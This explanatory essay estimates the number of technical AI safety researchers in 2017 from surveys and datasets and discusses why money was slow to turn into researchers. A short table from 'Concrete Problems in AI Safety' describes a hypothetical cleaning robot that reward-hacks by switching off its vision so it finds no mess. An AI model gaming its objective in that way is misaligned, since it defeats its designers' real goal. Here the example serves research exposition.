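# Talent constraints in technical AI safety: how many researchers there were in 2017 and why specialisation slowed recruitment

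## The claim made in 2017 and the terms it uses

Technical AI safety is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as intended. Examples include how to give a machine the right goal and how to keep it open to correction once it is running. AI policy, strategy and advocacy are separate work, though the same organisations often do both.

The field was young in 2017. Three years earlier, almost all of its work was done at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Since then, donors had arrived and companies had hired their first safety researchers. People who wanted the field to grow had come to believe that it grew slowly because newcomers needed long, specialised training, without guidance, before anyone would pay for their work.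 In their view, there were very few researchers, even though there was money for more.

Toon Alfrink made the claim most briefly in *Announcing AASAA* (2017), a post of 15 June on the discussion site LessWrong that proposed an open online course in AI safety. Alfrink wrote that the field had "only about 50 researchers" and was "mostly talent-constrained". Capable people were ready to change careers but could not find a way in. They had to learn each concept from the paper that introduced it, usually with nobody to answer questions, and had no assurance of paid work at the end.

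Alfrink later renamed the project Road to AI Safety Excellence. Its LessWrong wiki page, *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, gives the number as 100 instead of 50, but the sentences around it are almost the same. The page's revision history shows a part dated 31 January 2018 and mostly small edits after it, so most of the text was written by the end of that month.

Neither text gives a count, a list of names or a source for its number. The field may have doubled in about half a year, Alfrink may have heard a better guess, or the later figure may include people the earlier one left out. It is safest to treat 100 as a rough upper figure that still needs testing. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, also wrote in 2017 that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working directly on the problem, and his account of the problem includes strategy research as well as technical work.

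A reader of *Announcing AASAA* asked in the comments for evidence that AI safety was "talent-constrained". Alfrink pointed to a text from November 2015 and asked to hear if it was out of date. This was evidently 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), which brought the vocabulary into wide use among people choosing careers and donations for their social effect. The reader had only the impression, from a single conversation, that doctoral places in the area were very competitive, which would suggest that people at that level were waiting for places.

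### What the terms mean

Any count of technical AI safety researchers depends on how the field is defined. Wiblin distinguished technical research, which is work in mathematics and AI on controlling advanced systems, from strategy, which covers questions such as how governments should regulate AI. Under this definition, the count includes researchers who train programs to learn tasks from human ratings but excludes those who study arms races between states.

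Headcounts in this field usually use full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full working time, so two researchers who each spend half their week on safety count as one. The unit matters most for company laboratories, where people divided their time between safety and other work. AI Impacts estimated that OpenAI and Google Brain had between 0.5 and 1.5 FTE on safety at the end of 2016, and a single half-time researcher would fall within that range.

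Under 80,000 Hours' definition of talent constraint, a field is constrained by a skill X if adding a paid worker with that skill would produce much more progress than adding funding equal to the worker's salary. In economists' terms, output responds far more strongly to extra workers of that kind than to extra money for hiring them at market rates.

Under this definition, a talent constraint can exist only where something stops employers from turning money into staff. If they could hire such a worker for *w* whenever they liked, the two additions would be worth the same. 80,000 Hours named two obstacles in AI safety: the skills took many years to acquire, and few people were interested in the research. On this view, higher salaries would not help much.

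A field is funding-constrained when suitable people are available but there is no money to employ them. *Talent vs. funding constraints* illustrates both kinds of constraint with two imaginary organisations of ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable, so it is more talent-constrained. The other has under $1 million, can only just cover its costs, and has had to turn away several able people who wrote in asking for work, so more money would help it at once.

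Specialisation, finally, is the degree to which useful work needs knowledge and skill that people trained in other fields lack. For example, a physicist who programs well may still have to learn mathematical logic before following a proof about self-modifying machines. In a later clarification, *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, 80,000 Hours conceded that fields rarely lack talent in general. They lack particular skills, and the narrower the profile an employer needs, the harder the post is to fill. A talent gap may even be a sign that most able people could not easily contribute.

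### The field a newcomer met

A student who asked in 2017 what to study would have had two rather different answers.

One was mathematics. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* started from the observation that nobody knew how machines more intelligent than people would be built. MIRI's researchers therefore studied idealised agents, abstract descriptions of anything that reasons and chooses actions to reach a goal, hoping to find concepts that engineers could use later. An overview and six supporting papers introduced the topics, which included decision theory, world-models suited to an agent that is itself part of the world, and corrigibility (whether a system will cooperate when its makers try to correct it).

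Logical uncertainty, another of the six, illustrates the kind of work involved. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but no real machine does. A computer can hold a complete definition of π and still not know the fiftieth digit until it has calculated it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) uses the example of how to bet on that digit beforehand. MIRI wanted a sound theory of such bets, partly because an agent reasoning about an improved version of itself similarly cannot work through everything its successor will think. Little of this work required training a system or running an experiment.

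The other answer was machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data or from trial and error. Its main text was by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, who wrote about accidents: unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. They thought that talk of superintelligent machines was often needlessly speculative, and that the same concerns could take the form of experiments on systems that already existed. They described five problems through an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

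| Problem | What goes wrong | The robot's version |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The goal leaves out things that matter | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The goal has a loophole | It switches off its vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true goal is too costly to do often | It cannot ask about every object before throwing it out |
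| Safe exploration | Trying things out does damage | It puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The new setting differs from the training setting | It uses office habits on a factory floor |

The problems are easy to state but hard to solve. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalise the robot for any difference between the present state of the room and its state at the start. But then the robot has a reason to resist every change, even those made by other people. A better penalty would be based on the difference between the room and how it would have looked had the robot stood still. The robot would then not be penalised for other people's actions, but the designer would have to define doing nothing, and a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box could drop it. Amodei and colleagues left this as a research problem that a graduate student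 in machine learning could take up.

The two lines of research overlapped. In 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, on machine learning systems, which was to take about half its time. Everitt and colleagues compared the published agendas and found the same clusters of problems in several of them. The problem MIRI called value specification, getting a system to work towards the right goals, appears in the OpenAI and DeepMind agendas as reward gaming and side effects. The two lines differed much more in the preparation they required than in the questions they covered. When a commenter asked what background the proposed course would expect, Alfrink replied that some AI safety needed only algebra, some needed logic, machine learning or category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), and some had no formal statement.

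Few employers paid for either kind of work. Wiblin's list of places to work and the AI Impacts survey cover most of them. Daniel Dewey, who handled grants on AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, described some of the newer academic centres in a talk that year, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). The main ones were these:

- MIRI, a nonprofit, did the mathematical work described above and had the largest research group, with seven research fellows at the end of 2016.
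- Google DeepMind was building general learning systems and had a small technical safety group, most of whose members joined at the end of 2016.
- OpenAI, founded in 2015 with $1 billion in pledges, did machine learning research and worked with DeepMind on systems that learn from human ratings of their behaviour.
- Google Brain, another deep learning group at Google, employed three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, though few if any of its staff worked on safety full time.
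- The Future of Humanity Institute did technical and strategic research side by side.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, newly founded under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, studied how machines could learn what people want.
- The Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms had a recent grant from Open Philanthropy for Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues, and expected more students in the autumn.
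- Two Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, housed academics who worked on technical and strategic questions.

The Future of Life Institute was also funding smaller university projects. Everitt and Hutter worked on formal theories of general intelligence at the Australian National University. Someone finishing a doctorate in 2017 had very few serious employers in the field to apply to.

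### Three claims in one

Alfrink's account combines three separate claims: that the field was small, that it was limited by a shortage of people rather than money, and that specialisation caused this shortage. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others.

The size of the field depends partly on how it is defined. AI Impacts included only organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It left out research on verification and control in mainstream computer science because its relevance was hard to judge. Amodei and colleagues pointed to a large existing machine learning literature on robustness and safe exploration, and counting all of that work makes the field much bigger. On the narrow definition, the figure of 50 to 100 is plausible for 2017, but it is long out of date. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives about 600 full-time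 equivalents in technical work.

A small field may be short of funding rather than people. The claim that people were the limit is also stronger than it looks, since 80,000 Hours later stressed that an organisation can lack both money and skills, or neither, and several that it surveyed in 2018 reported neither shortage. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) was more guarded than Alfrink's sentence, saying only that "some organisations", particularly those with strong academic ties, appeared to find hiring harder than fundraising. In 2017, Wiblin still made an exception for groups that could not get academic grants. His example was MIRI, so the largest research group in the field was still short of money. More recent versions of the claim are narrower. MATS Research, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, reported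 a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise others.

Specialisation is the least secure of the three, and Alfrink did not rely on it alone. The same announcement also attributes the field's low standing in universities to lack of exposure, since students had never met the subject and more of them would take it up if they did. Dewey went further and said that academic machine learning already contained people with the skills that safety research needed. He said it lacked professors to take on students, students who wanted to work on these problems, and workshops where they could meet. Grants could help to supply all of these. If Dewey was right, a donor could have relieved much of the shortage by funding a professor, at least for the machine learning half of the field. His argument applies much less to MIRI's half, which required logic and decision theory that were not part of a normal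 training in machine learning.

One of Alfrink's commenters raised a further difficulty with blaming specialisation. Some of the complexity newcomers face is inherent in the ideas, but much of it is accidental and comes from researchers who are good at research but poor at explaining it. The accidental part is usually called research debt, the extra effort each newcomer must make because nobody has explained or summarised the results well. Both kinds look the same to an outsider because both involve months of hard reading. An online course like the one Alfrink proposed could reduce research debt, but students would still have to learn the logic.

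## How many researchers there were in 2017

The best evidence on Alfrink's two numbers is a survey that Seb Farquhar wrote in February 2017, four months before the announcement, and that AI Impacts republished. Farquhar mainly counted money but also estimated how many staff there were at the end of 2016. The survey lists seven research fellows at MIRI, 0.5 to 1.5 FTE at OpenAI and Google Brain, and 3 to 4 FTE at Google DeepMind. The total for the four employers is 10.5 to 12.5 FTE if the range for OpenAI and Google Brain covers both companies together, or 11 to 14 if it applies to each.

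The company figures are uncertain. Farquhar's estimate for DeepMind came from anecdotes about hiring, which the company had not confirmed. For industry in general, Farquhar asked some of the researchers and some people outside the companies how much time was spent on safety. Several important researchers had also just moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which made the company teams bigger without adding anyone to the field.

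University researchers are harder to count. According to the same survey, more than 50 organisations had an explicit AI safety programme in 2016. Many of these were small university projects with grants from the Future of Life Institute, and others did strategy or outreach. Farquhar gave no staff numbers for them. According to Dewey, an academic grant usually paid for part of a professor's time and much of several students' time. A large grant, like those to Berkeley and Montreal, might therefore fund a few FTE, and a small one less than one. It is unclear how many people the new centres added during 2017. Farquhar noted only that slow hiring, if it happened, would limit spending, and Dewey still hoped to involve Montreal's new students.

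Wiblin's figure of "fewer than 100 people" may well come from a survey of budgets, so it is probably not an independent headcount. Wiblin cited the same reference for it as for an estimate that the world would spend $9 million on the problem in 2017. MIRI spent about $250,000 for each research fellow, and at that rate $9 million would pay for 36 researchers. Doctoral students cost less, so the money could pay for more people, but it also had to cover strategy and outreach.

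### What people recalled later

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a lower number in 2022. He argued on Twitter that the field was far from saturated because it had about ten groups of about ten researchers each, or 100 people, up from about 30 in 2017. That is growth of 27% a year. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) lists his remark among earlier estimates.

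According to 80,000 Hours' careers guide *AI safety fieldbuilding*, "only a few dozen people" were working full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand were by 2025. The guide adds no new evidence about 2017, because a note cites Todd and McAleese as the sources. The comparison may exaggerate the growth, because the 2025 figure includes people working on policy, governance and advocacy, while Todd was talking about researchers in AI safety groups.

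Other estimates in McAleese's list suggest that the field stayed small for several more years. A Vox article put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 50 in 2020. A presentation gave a figure of fewer than 100 in 2021, and two forum posts from 2022 gave figures of 100 to 200 and about 150. If Vox was right, either the field had hardly grown in three years or Alfrink's estimate of 50 for 2017 was too high. People may also have been repeating a familiar round number. None of these estimates comes with a list of names to check.

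Three years after the announcement, Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) compared counts of the field that ranged from 37 to 778 people. Leech knew of 37 people who worked on safety full time, and 94 had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion among safety researchers. A yearly literature review by a writer known as Larks covered about 110 AI researchers who had published in 2019. AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in the field, listed 778 people, but many of them worked on other global risks or were no longer active.

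### Working back from later counts

McAleese listed organisations and estimated the number of staff at each. The 2022 version covered work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and left out nearer problems such as the safety of self-driving cars. McAleese counted engineers and analysts as researchers. To make the estimates, McAleese looked at staff pages, asked employees, collected author names from publications and used LinkedIn. The total was 277 technical FTE, which McAleese rounded to 300, with a range of 99 to 558.

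That range is wider than it needs to be, because McAleese added up the lowest plausible figure for every organisation, and then the highest, and it is very unlikely that all 22 estimates would be wrong in the same direction. A bigger concern is the largest entry, a category called "Other" with 80 independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes. An earlier version counted Alignment Forum authors who were already listed under their employers, until a reader pointed out the overlap and McAleese checked the authors one by one.

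For *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese compiled a new list of 70 technical organisations with 629 FTE, of which 604 were at organisations still active. The rows add up to 629, although the published table still gives the total as 645. Each entry has a founding year and one staff figure, so one can estimate the 2017 total from the list, but the result depends almost entirely on how one assumes the organisations grew.

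McAleese's simple model assumes that every group had its present size from the day it was founded. This gives a total of 110 people for the 11 groups in the dataset founded by 2017. It also produces an implausible jump from 56 people in 2015 to 108 in 2016, because five new groups are counted at full size in their first year. One reader who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research. McAleese agreed that the 2015 figure was too high and suggested that a more realistic model would start each group with one person and have it grow linearly.

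For a group founded in year *F* that had *N* people in 2025, the straight-line estimate for 2017 is

1 + (*N* − 1) × (2017 − *F*) / (2025 − *F*).

DeepMind, founded in 2010 and listed with 30 people, counts as 14.5 people in 2017 (1 + 29 × 7/15). For MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, the line ends in 2024, the year their technical research closed according to the dataset. Most entries under personal names are university research groups.

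| Group | Founded | FTE in the dataset | Straight-line FTE in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | 10 | 7.4 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 30 | 14.5 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 2011 | 1 | 1.0 |
| GoodAI | 2014 | 5 | 2.1 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | 2016 | 9 | 1.9 |
| David Krueger | 2016 | 15 | 2.6 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | 10 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 2016 | 15 | 2.6 |
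| Truthful AI | 2016 | 3 | 1.2 |
| CORAL | 2017 | 2 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | | **110** | **43** |

The 2022 dataset gives nearly the same figure. In that dataset, McAleese had already assumed that each group grew linearly from zero. On that assumption, the seven groups founded before 2017 had a total of 39 FTE that year. The agreement is only limited confirmation, because the two datasets have the same author and list mostly the same groups.

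Both back-casts greatly overestimate DeepMind's safety staff. Farquhar's estimate for the end of 2016 was 3 to 4 FTE, about a quarter of the 14.5 in the table and about an eighth of the 30 that the constant-size model implies. The error comes from using DeepMind's founding year, 2010, as the starting point. Most of its safety researchers arrived at the end of 2016, so the line starts several years too early. A line from 3.5 people at the end of 2016 to 30 in 2025 would give about 6 at the end of 2017.

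The Krueger entry has a similar error. The dataset now lists the group with 15 people and gives its founding year as 2016, but Wiblin's 2017 article describes Krueger as a doctoral student. In 2022, McAleese had called the founding years for the Krueger and Steinhardt groups "rough guesses". The error inflates the 2017 count by two or three people under the straight-line model and by 15 under the constant-size model.

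Farquhar's figures can replace the modelled ones for MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI. Removing those three organisations lowers the straight-line total from the 2025 dataset from 43 to about 18, and adding Farquhar's 10.5 to 14 raises it to between 29 and 32. The same substitution in the 2022 dataset gives 25 to 29. Both ranges are close to Todd's 30, and they are probably the best estimate of how many people worked in groups that a later observer would still recognise.

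But a back-cast counts only groups that someone later listed. The 2025 dataset has ten technical groups founded by 2016, while Farquhar knew of more than 50 organisations with safety programmes in that year. Part of the gap is organisations that worked on strategy or outreach. Much of the rest must be small university projects that ended when their grants ran out, mostly in 2017 and 2018. A professor who spent two years on a safety grant and then went back to other work was in the field in 2017 but would not appear in a list made in 2025.

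### How the definition changes the total

The figures so far cover only people whose work was described as AI safety, by themselves or by others in the field. Leech thought this was far too narrow. Mainstream computer scientists were already working on robustness, on making learned systems easier to inspect, and on learning goals from human behaviour. Some of their results would help with advanced systems, whether or not they intended this.

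To estimate how much, Leech started with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which came to between 84,000 and 103,000, and multiplied it by the share of their work that was relevant:

relevant share = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*).

*C* is the share of AI research aimed at making systems more capable, and *S* is the share aimed at making present systems safe. *CS* is the part of capabilities research that also helps with present safety. For example, a classifier that is robust to noise is both more useful and safer. *SL* is the part of present safety research that would also help control a far more advanced system.

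As an example with invented numbers, suppose that there are 90,000 researchers, that 90% of their work is on capabilities and 2% on present safety, that 5% of the capabilities work also helps with present safety, and that 5% of all present safety work carries over to advanced systems. The relevant share is then 0.05 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.02), or about 0.3%, which is roughly 290 people. Leech also treated this adjacent work as 80% less effective than the same amount of work aimed directly at the problem, so the 290 are equivalent to about 58 specialists.

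*SL* multiplies both terms in the formula. If 10% of present safety work carries over instead of 5%, the total doubles, and if none does, the total is zero. Nobody has measured *SL*, and researchers disagreed strongly about it. Leech was confident that the academic contribution was notable but had little confidence in the particular estimates, and warned readers not to trust the model's averages.

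Several readers thought that even an 80% discount was too small. One estimated that self-described safety researchers do about 70% of the valuable work, arguing that the core problems need people who are deliberately trying to solve them. Another pointed out that the same reasoning would make almost any cause look crowded. Universities employ many people who study animals, and some of their findings are relevant to animal welfare, but few people would conclude that animal welfare has plenty of researchers. Leech's own examples somewhat support the critics. They include nine relevant ideas from about two decades of mainstream research, but also two results from safety researchers in 2019 alone that seemed more significant.

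The boundary between the two populations also changes over time. Leech used the Stanford Center for AI Safety as an example of mainstream work on the right topics that never mentioned advanced AI or alignment. Five years later, McAleese listed the same centre as a technical safety organisation with 20 FTE. Its staff may have entered the count without changing what they worked on.

How much this matters for a total is clearest in a comparison by Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, which 80,000 Hours used for its own profile of the problem. Hilton estimated the technical field of 2022 in three ways:

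| Method | 90% range, technical FTE | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Staff listed in the AI Watch database | 76 to 536 | 196 |
| McAleese's list of organisations, slightly adjusted | 110 to 552 | 267 |
| Leech's method, including relevant academic work | 125 to 1,848 | 580 |

Including mainstream academics doubles or triples the mean and raises the top of the range by even more. Hilton then took the geometric mean of the three, which is about 310, and published a total of around 400 people with strategy and advocacy included. The final number is a compromise between definitions and doesn't describe any one group of people. Hilton acknowledged that the estimate was rough. It took about two days, and an earlier estimate of 300 had taken three or four hours. Hilton thought more work would not have changed anybody's decision, since the field would be very neglected with either 300 or 400 people.

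No one has published a 2017 estimate using Leech's method. The mainstream contribution must have been larger then relative to the specialists, because there were so few of them. If it was even a third of what Hilton's figures imply for 2022, the wide definition would give a field of 100 to 200 FTE. Alfrink clearly did not mean this wider field, since a machine learning professor who worked on robustness already had a salary, colleagues and students, and did not need a course to enter it.

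Whether an estimate counts people or FTE also matters, and may explain more of the confusion over 50 and 100. Of the 94 Alignment Forum authors in Leech's list, 37 were full-time. Alfrink and Wiblin both wrote of researchers or people, not FTE. Counting everyone who did some technical safety work would have given a much higher number than counting FTE, even from the same list of names.

### Growth since 2017

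McAleese's figure of 604 active technical FTE in 2025 implies annual growth of 24% if the field had 110 in 2017, 39% if it had 43, and 46% if it had Todd's 30. McAleese's own growth rate is 21% a year, fitted to the whole period from 2010, but it comes from the constant-size model. A model that overstates the field's size in the early years will understate its growth, so 21% is almost certainly too low.

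The growth rate between the two datasets is also uncertain. The total rose from 277 in 2022 to 604 in 2025, or about 30% a year. But the 2022 total included the 80 people under "Other", and the 2025 list has hardly any independent researchers. Excluding those 80 raises the rate to 45% a year. However, some of the organisations McAleese added in 2025 already existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier list, which makes growth look faster than it was.

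Only about 90 of the 604 FTE are at groups that the dataset dates to 2017 or earlier. The other 85% are at newer organisations, such as Anthropic (40 FTE), the evaluation group METR (31) and the British government's AI Security Institute (50). McAleese's 2022 forecast for 2025, which extended the earlier trend, was 484 FTE, about 20% too low.

The 604 is probably too low as well. Readers of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* were surprised by how few people it counted at the large laboratories, and one thought that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 members, against the 30 in the dataset. McAleese estimated the size of these teams from their research agendas and publications, and counted only teams that worked on safety full time. This leaves out employees who spend part of their time on safety, who could add up to a lot at a company with thousands of engineers. McAleese accepted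 that the laboratories' figures might be too low, given how quickly the laboratories had grown. McAleese called the final number for each organisation "an intuitive guess" based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work.

Another reader made a more general argument, noting that McAleese's figures for past years had all risen between the 2022 and 2025 versions. The estimate for 2016, for example, went from fewer than 50 technical researchers to more than 100. If each new survey finds people who had been in the field for years, the latest one is presumably missing some too. The reader suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTE in 2025. McAleese replied that much of the revision came from the switch to the constant-size model. This is a good answer for 2016, but the later list also includes more organisations, so the reader's argument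 still has some force.

The dataset also overcounts in places. It includes 20 FTE at the training programme MATS, 18 at Constellation and 10 at the London Initiative for AI Safety. The last two mainly provide offices and events for other people's research, so some of these 48 may be organisers or researchers also counted under their employers. This overcount is much smaller than the likely undercount at the laboratories.

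The number of BlueDot Impact alumni working in AI safety supports the view that the published totals are low. BlueDot's online AI safety courses have reached more than 7,000 people, and according to 80,000 Hours nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in the field. McAleese's total for 2025 was 1,100, including about 500 non-technical staff. If both numbers were right and used the same definition, about nine in ten people in AI safety would have come through BlueDot. It is much more likely that the field is larger than 1,100, or that many BlueDot alumni have jobs McAleese would not have counted.

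Only a looser estimate is available for 2026. *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, an online essay, quotes a figure of "a few thousand people" working on the most important risks from advanced AI. The figure appears to come from 80,000 Hours and covers policy as well as technical work. Extending McAleese's dataset by one year at 24% to 39% growth gives 750 to 840 technical FTE. With the suggested correction for missing people, the total would be between 1,100 and 1,700. Training programmes have become large relative to the field, with about 2,000 research fellows expected in 2026 alone.

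### A range for 2017

Under the narrow definition, the groups in McAleese's datasets come to an estimated 25 to 32 FTE in 2017, with Farquhar's figures in place of the modelled ones. This leaves out university projects that later disappeared. Farquhar's 50 or more organisations include about 40 that are not in the 2025 dataset. If 30 of them did technical work, and each took up a quarter to a half of one person's time, they add 8 to 15 FTE. Both assumptions are guesses, but they fit Leech's impression in 2020 that perhaps a third of self-described safety work took place at universities. Hiring during 2017 at MIRI and the companies might add another 3 to 6.

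The total for the end of 2017 is 36 to 53 full-time-equivalent researchers. Each part is uncertain, so a fair range is 30 to 60, with a central estimate of 45.

Two other estimates fit this range. The reader who remembered at most 30 researchers in 2015 implies a limit of between 44 and 59 for 2017, if the field grew by 21% to 40% a year. Todd's estimate of 30 is at the bottom of the range, as one would expect if Todd was thinking of established groups and not of professors with small grants. The Vox figure of 50 for 2020 is harder to fit, but if it is accurate, the number of researchers in 2017 was probably near the low end.

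The total could be 110 only if DeepMind had 30 safety researchers in 2017, when it had 3 or 4 at the start of the year, and a doctoral student was running a group of 15. For the total to be well under 30, either most of the university grants produced almost no safety research, or the Future of Humanity Institute did much less technical work than the datasets indicate. The institute's work is the more doubtful of the two, because Farquhar described its technical work in 2014 as limited, and McAleese's figures give it about seven technical researchers in 2017.

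Alfrink's 50 is therefore a good estimate of the working time that went into technical AI safety. His 100 is too high by that measure but reasonable as a count of people. If the mix of full-time and part-time researchers was the same as in Leech's list, and the part-timers spent a quarter of their time on safety on average, 45 FTE would have been about 80 people.

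## Why more money did not quickly bring more researchers

In 2017, a reader asked Alfrink for evidence that the field was short of people, and Alfrink quoted a paragraph that Benjamin Todd had written for 80,000 Hours in November 2015. Todd wrote that the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had just won large academic grants for safety research, but might not find able people for every post. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it estimated would fund the remaining good proposals. Todd also knew of other major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay safety researchers but thought there were too few good ones.

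This was the background to Todd's claim that higher salaries would not help much.

The Open Philanthropy grant is the best evidence in the paragraph. According to 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy might eventually give away $8 billion, yet $1 million covered every remaining proposal it rated highly. That fits a shortage of people, although it reflects one funder's standards in one round of applications. The remark about the two institutes was only a prediction, and Todd did not name the billionaires.

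Todd expected the imbalance to grow. He estimated that donations from people who had taken well-paid jobs in order to give would rise about tenfold in a couple of years. Open Philanthropy planned to increase its giving across all causes from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions. Todd knew of nothing that would make the number of people able to do the work grow at a similar speed.

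### What the field spent

Farquhar's survey of February 2017, which AI Impacts republished, gives the best record of how much of this money reached the field. The original post for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) breaks the spending down as follows, in millions of dollars:

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
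| Technical work at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical work at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26, without the training |
| **Total** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.56** | **9.09** |

Farquhar published two forecasts for 2017. The lower one, $9.09 million, includes nothing for rationality training because the Center for Applied Rationality had not released its estimates for the year. The higher one, $10.5 million, appears in the heading for a set of charts that assume the Center would spend $1 million. That assumption explains all but about $0.4 million of the difference. Neither forecast includes Bengio's new centre in Montreal or the next round of Future of Life Institute grants.

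Both forecasts also depend on guesses about how fast the new centres could grow, which Farquhar had not checked with the centres. Farquhar warned that slow hiring there would hold spending down. If people were the limit, one would expect donors to announce large sums that the centres then spend slowly. The MIT Media Lab, for example, had just announced a $27 million centre, about three times the forecast for the whole field, without saying exactly what it would do.

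However, slow spending can also have administrative causes, which would delay it even in a field with plenty of qualified applicants. Farquhar assumed that holders of Future of Life Institute grants spent nothing in 2015, 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, partly because grants take months to pass through university administration.

Spending on technical research at universities also counts against the strongest version of Todd's claim. It rose from nothing to $1.22 million in the first year after the grants. Evidently, grants could fund some research within about a year, at least by professors and students who already had most of the skills.

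The company figures are harder to interpret. Farquhar put the cost of a company researcher at roughly $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. Someone who moved to OpenAI from a lightly funded post at a charity would cost about ten times as much, without adding to the number of researchers in the field. Spending by companies rose by $0.9 million in 2016, and three such moves could account for all of it. Several important researchers did move that year, so Farquhar cautioned that spending had probably grown faster than output. The moves may still have been worthwhile. Farquhar thought it conceivable that a researcher at DeepMind was worth ten times as much as the same person elsewhere, and a charity that lost someone could try to fill the post again.

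### Paying more for the same people

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, set out the economics with a simple identity. If researchers are the only cost, then

*E* = *N* × *w*,

where *E* is spending, *N* is the number of researchers and *w* is their average wage. An increase in *E* can raise *N*, *w* or both.

Suppose a field has 40 trained researchers who earn $100,000 each, so *E* is $4 million, and donors add $1 million a year for salaries. If ten more trained people are looking for work at that wage, all ten get jobs and *N* rises to 50. If there are none, employers can only bid for the 40 people already in the field, so the average wage rises to $125,000 and *N* stays at 40.

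A laboratory with new money can offer $150,000 and hire five people from its rivals, so to that laboratory money appears to buy researchers. The rivals now have five empty posts and may well report a shortage of talent. Romer made the same point about tax credits for research. One firm can expand, but all firms together cannot employ more scientists than exist.

In practice, the number of researchers is rarely completely fixed. If wages had to rise by 5% to attract 1% more people, the extra $1 million in the example would add one or two researchers. Each would cost the donors more than $600,000, because most of the money would go to raises for the 40 existing researchers.

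In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) measured this effect for US government research spending. Most of that spending goes on pay, and the number of research workers rises little when wages do, so Goolsbee compared changes in federal spending with the wages of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a regular survey of American households. Between 1980 and 1984, during a defence build-up, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of national income. Goolsbee's estimates, as reported by Romer, imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%.

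The wage data ran from 1968 to 1994. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article on the study, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not get the same increases. This makes the defence money a more likely cause, since a general boom in engineering would have raised their pay too. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what government research spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. Firms without government money also lost out, because they had to match the higher wages.

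The study supports the mechanism behind Todd's argument but does not show how large the effect was in AI safety. In the 1980s example, pay rose by roughly half as much as spending, so some of the money probably funded additional research. More importantly, a country cannot quickly find more physicists, whereas AI safety in 2017 was a tiny field next to a very large one, computer science. If the supply of safety researchers was fixed, the cause must have been something other than a general shortage of computer scientists, such as missing skills, lack of interest or employers' doubts about them.

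The supply of researchers also responds more over a longer period. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) studied changes in the research budgets of five US agencies since the Second World War. It found that more non-defence funding led to more innovation and higher business productivity in the long run, with an implied return of 140 to 210%. The funding could hardly have had such returns if all of it had gone into higher wages.

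How quickly people respond to more money in a field depends partly on what they know about careers there. Romer had an assistant ask 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering for application material. None provided figures on what their graduates earned, even after a second request, while seven of ten business schools included such figures in the first packet. Students cannot choose a career for its pay if they do not know what it pays. A newcomer to AI safety knew even less, since the field had few employers and no standard qualification that led to a job.

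Romer therefore wanted the government to fund the supply of scientists and engineers directly, with training grants for universities and fellowships for graduate students, instead of only helping firms to hire. In AI safety, this would mean that a donor could do more by paying people while they learned than by raising the salaries of trained researchers, though it would still take years to work.

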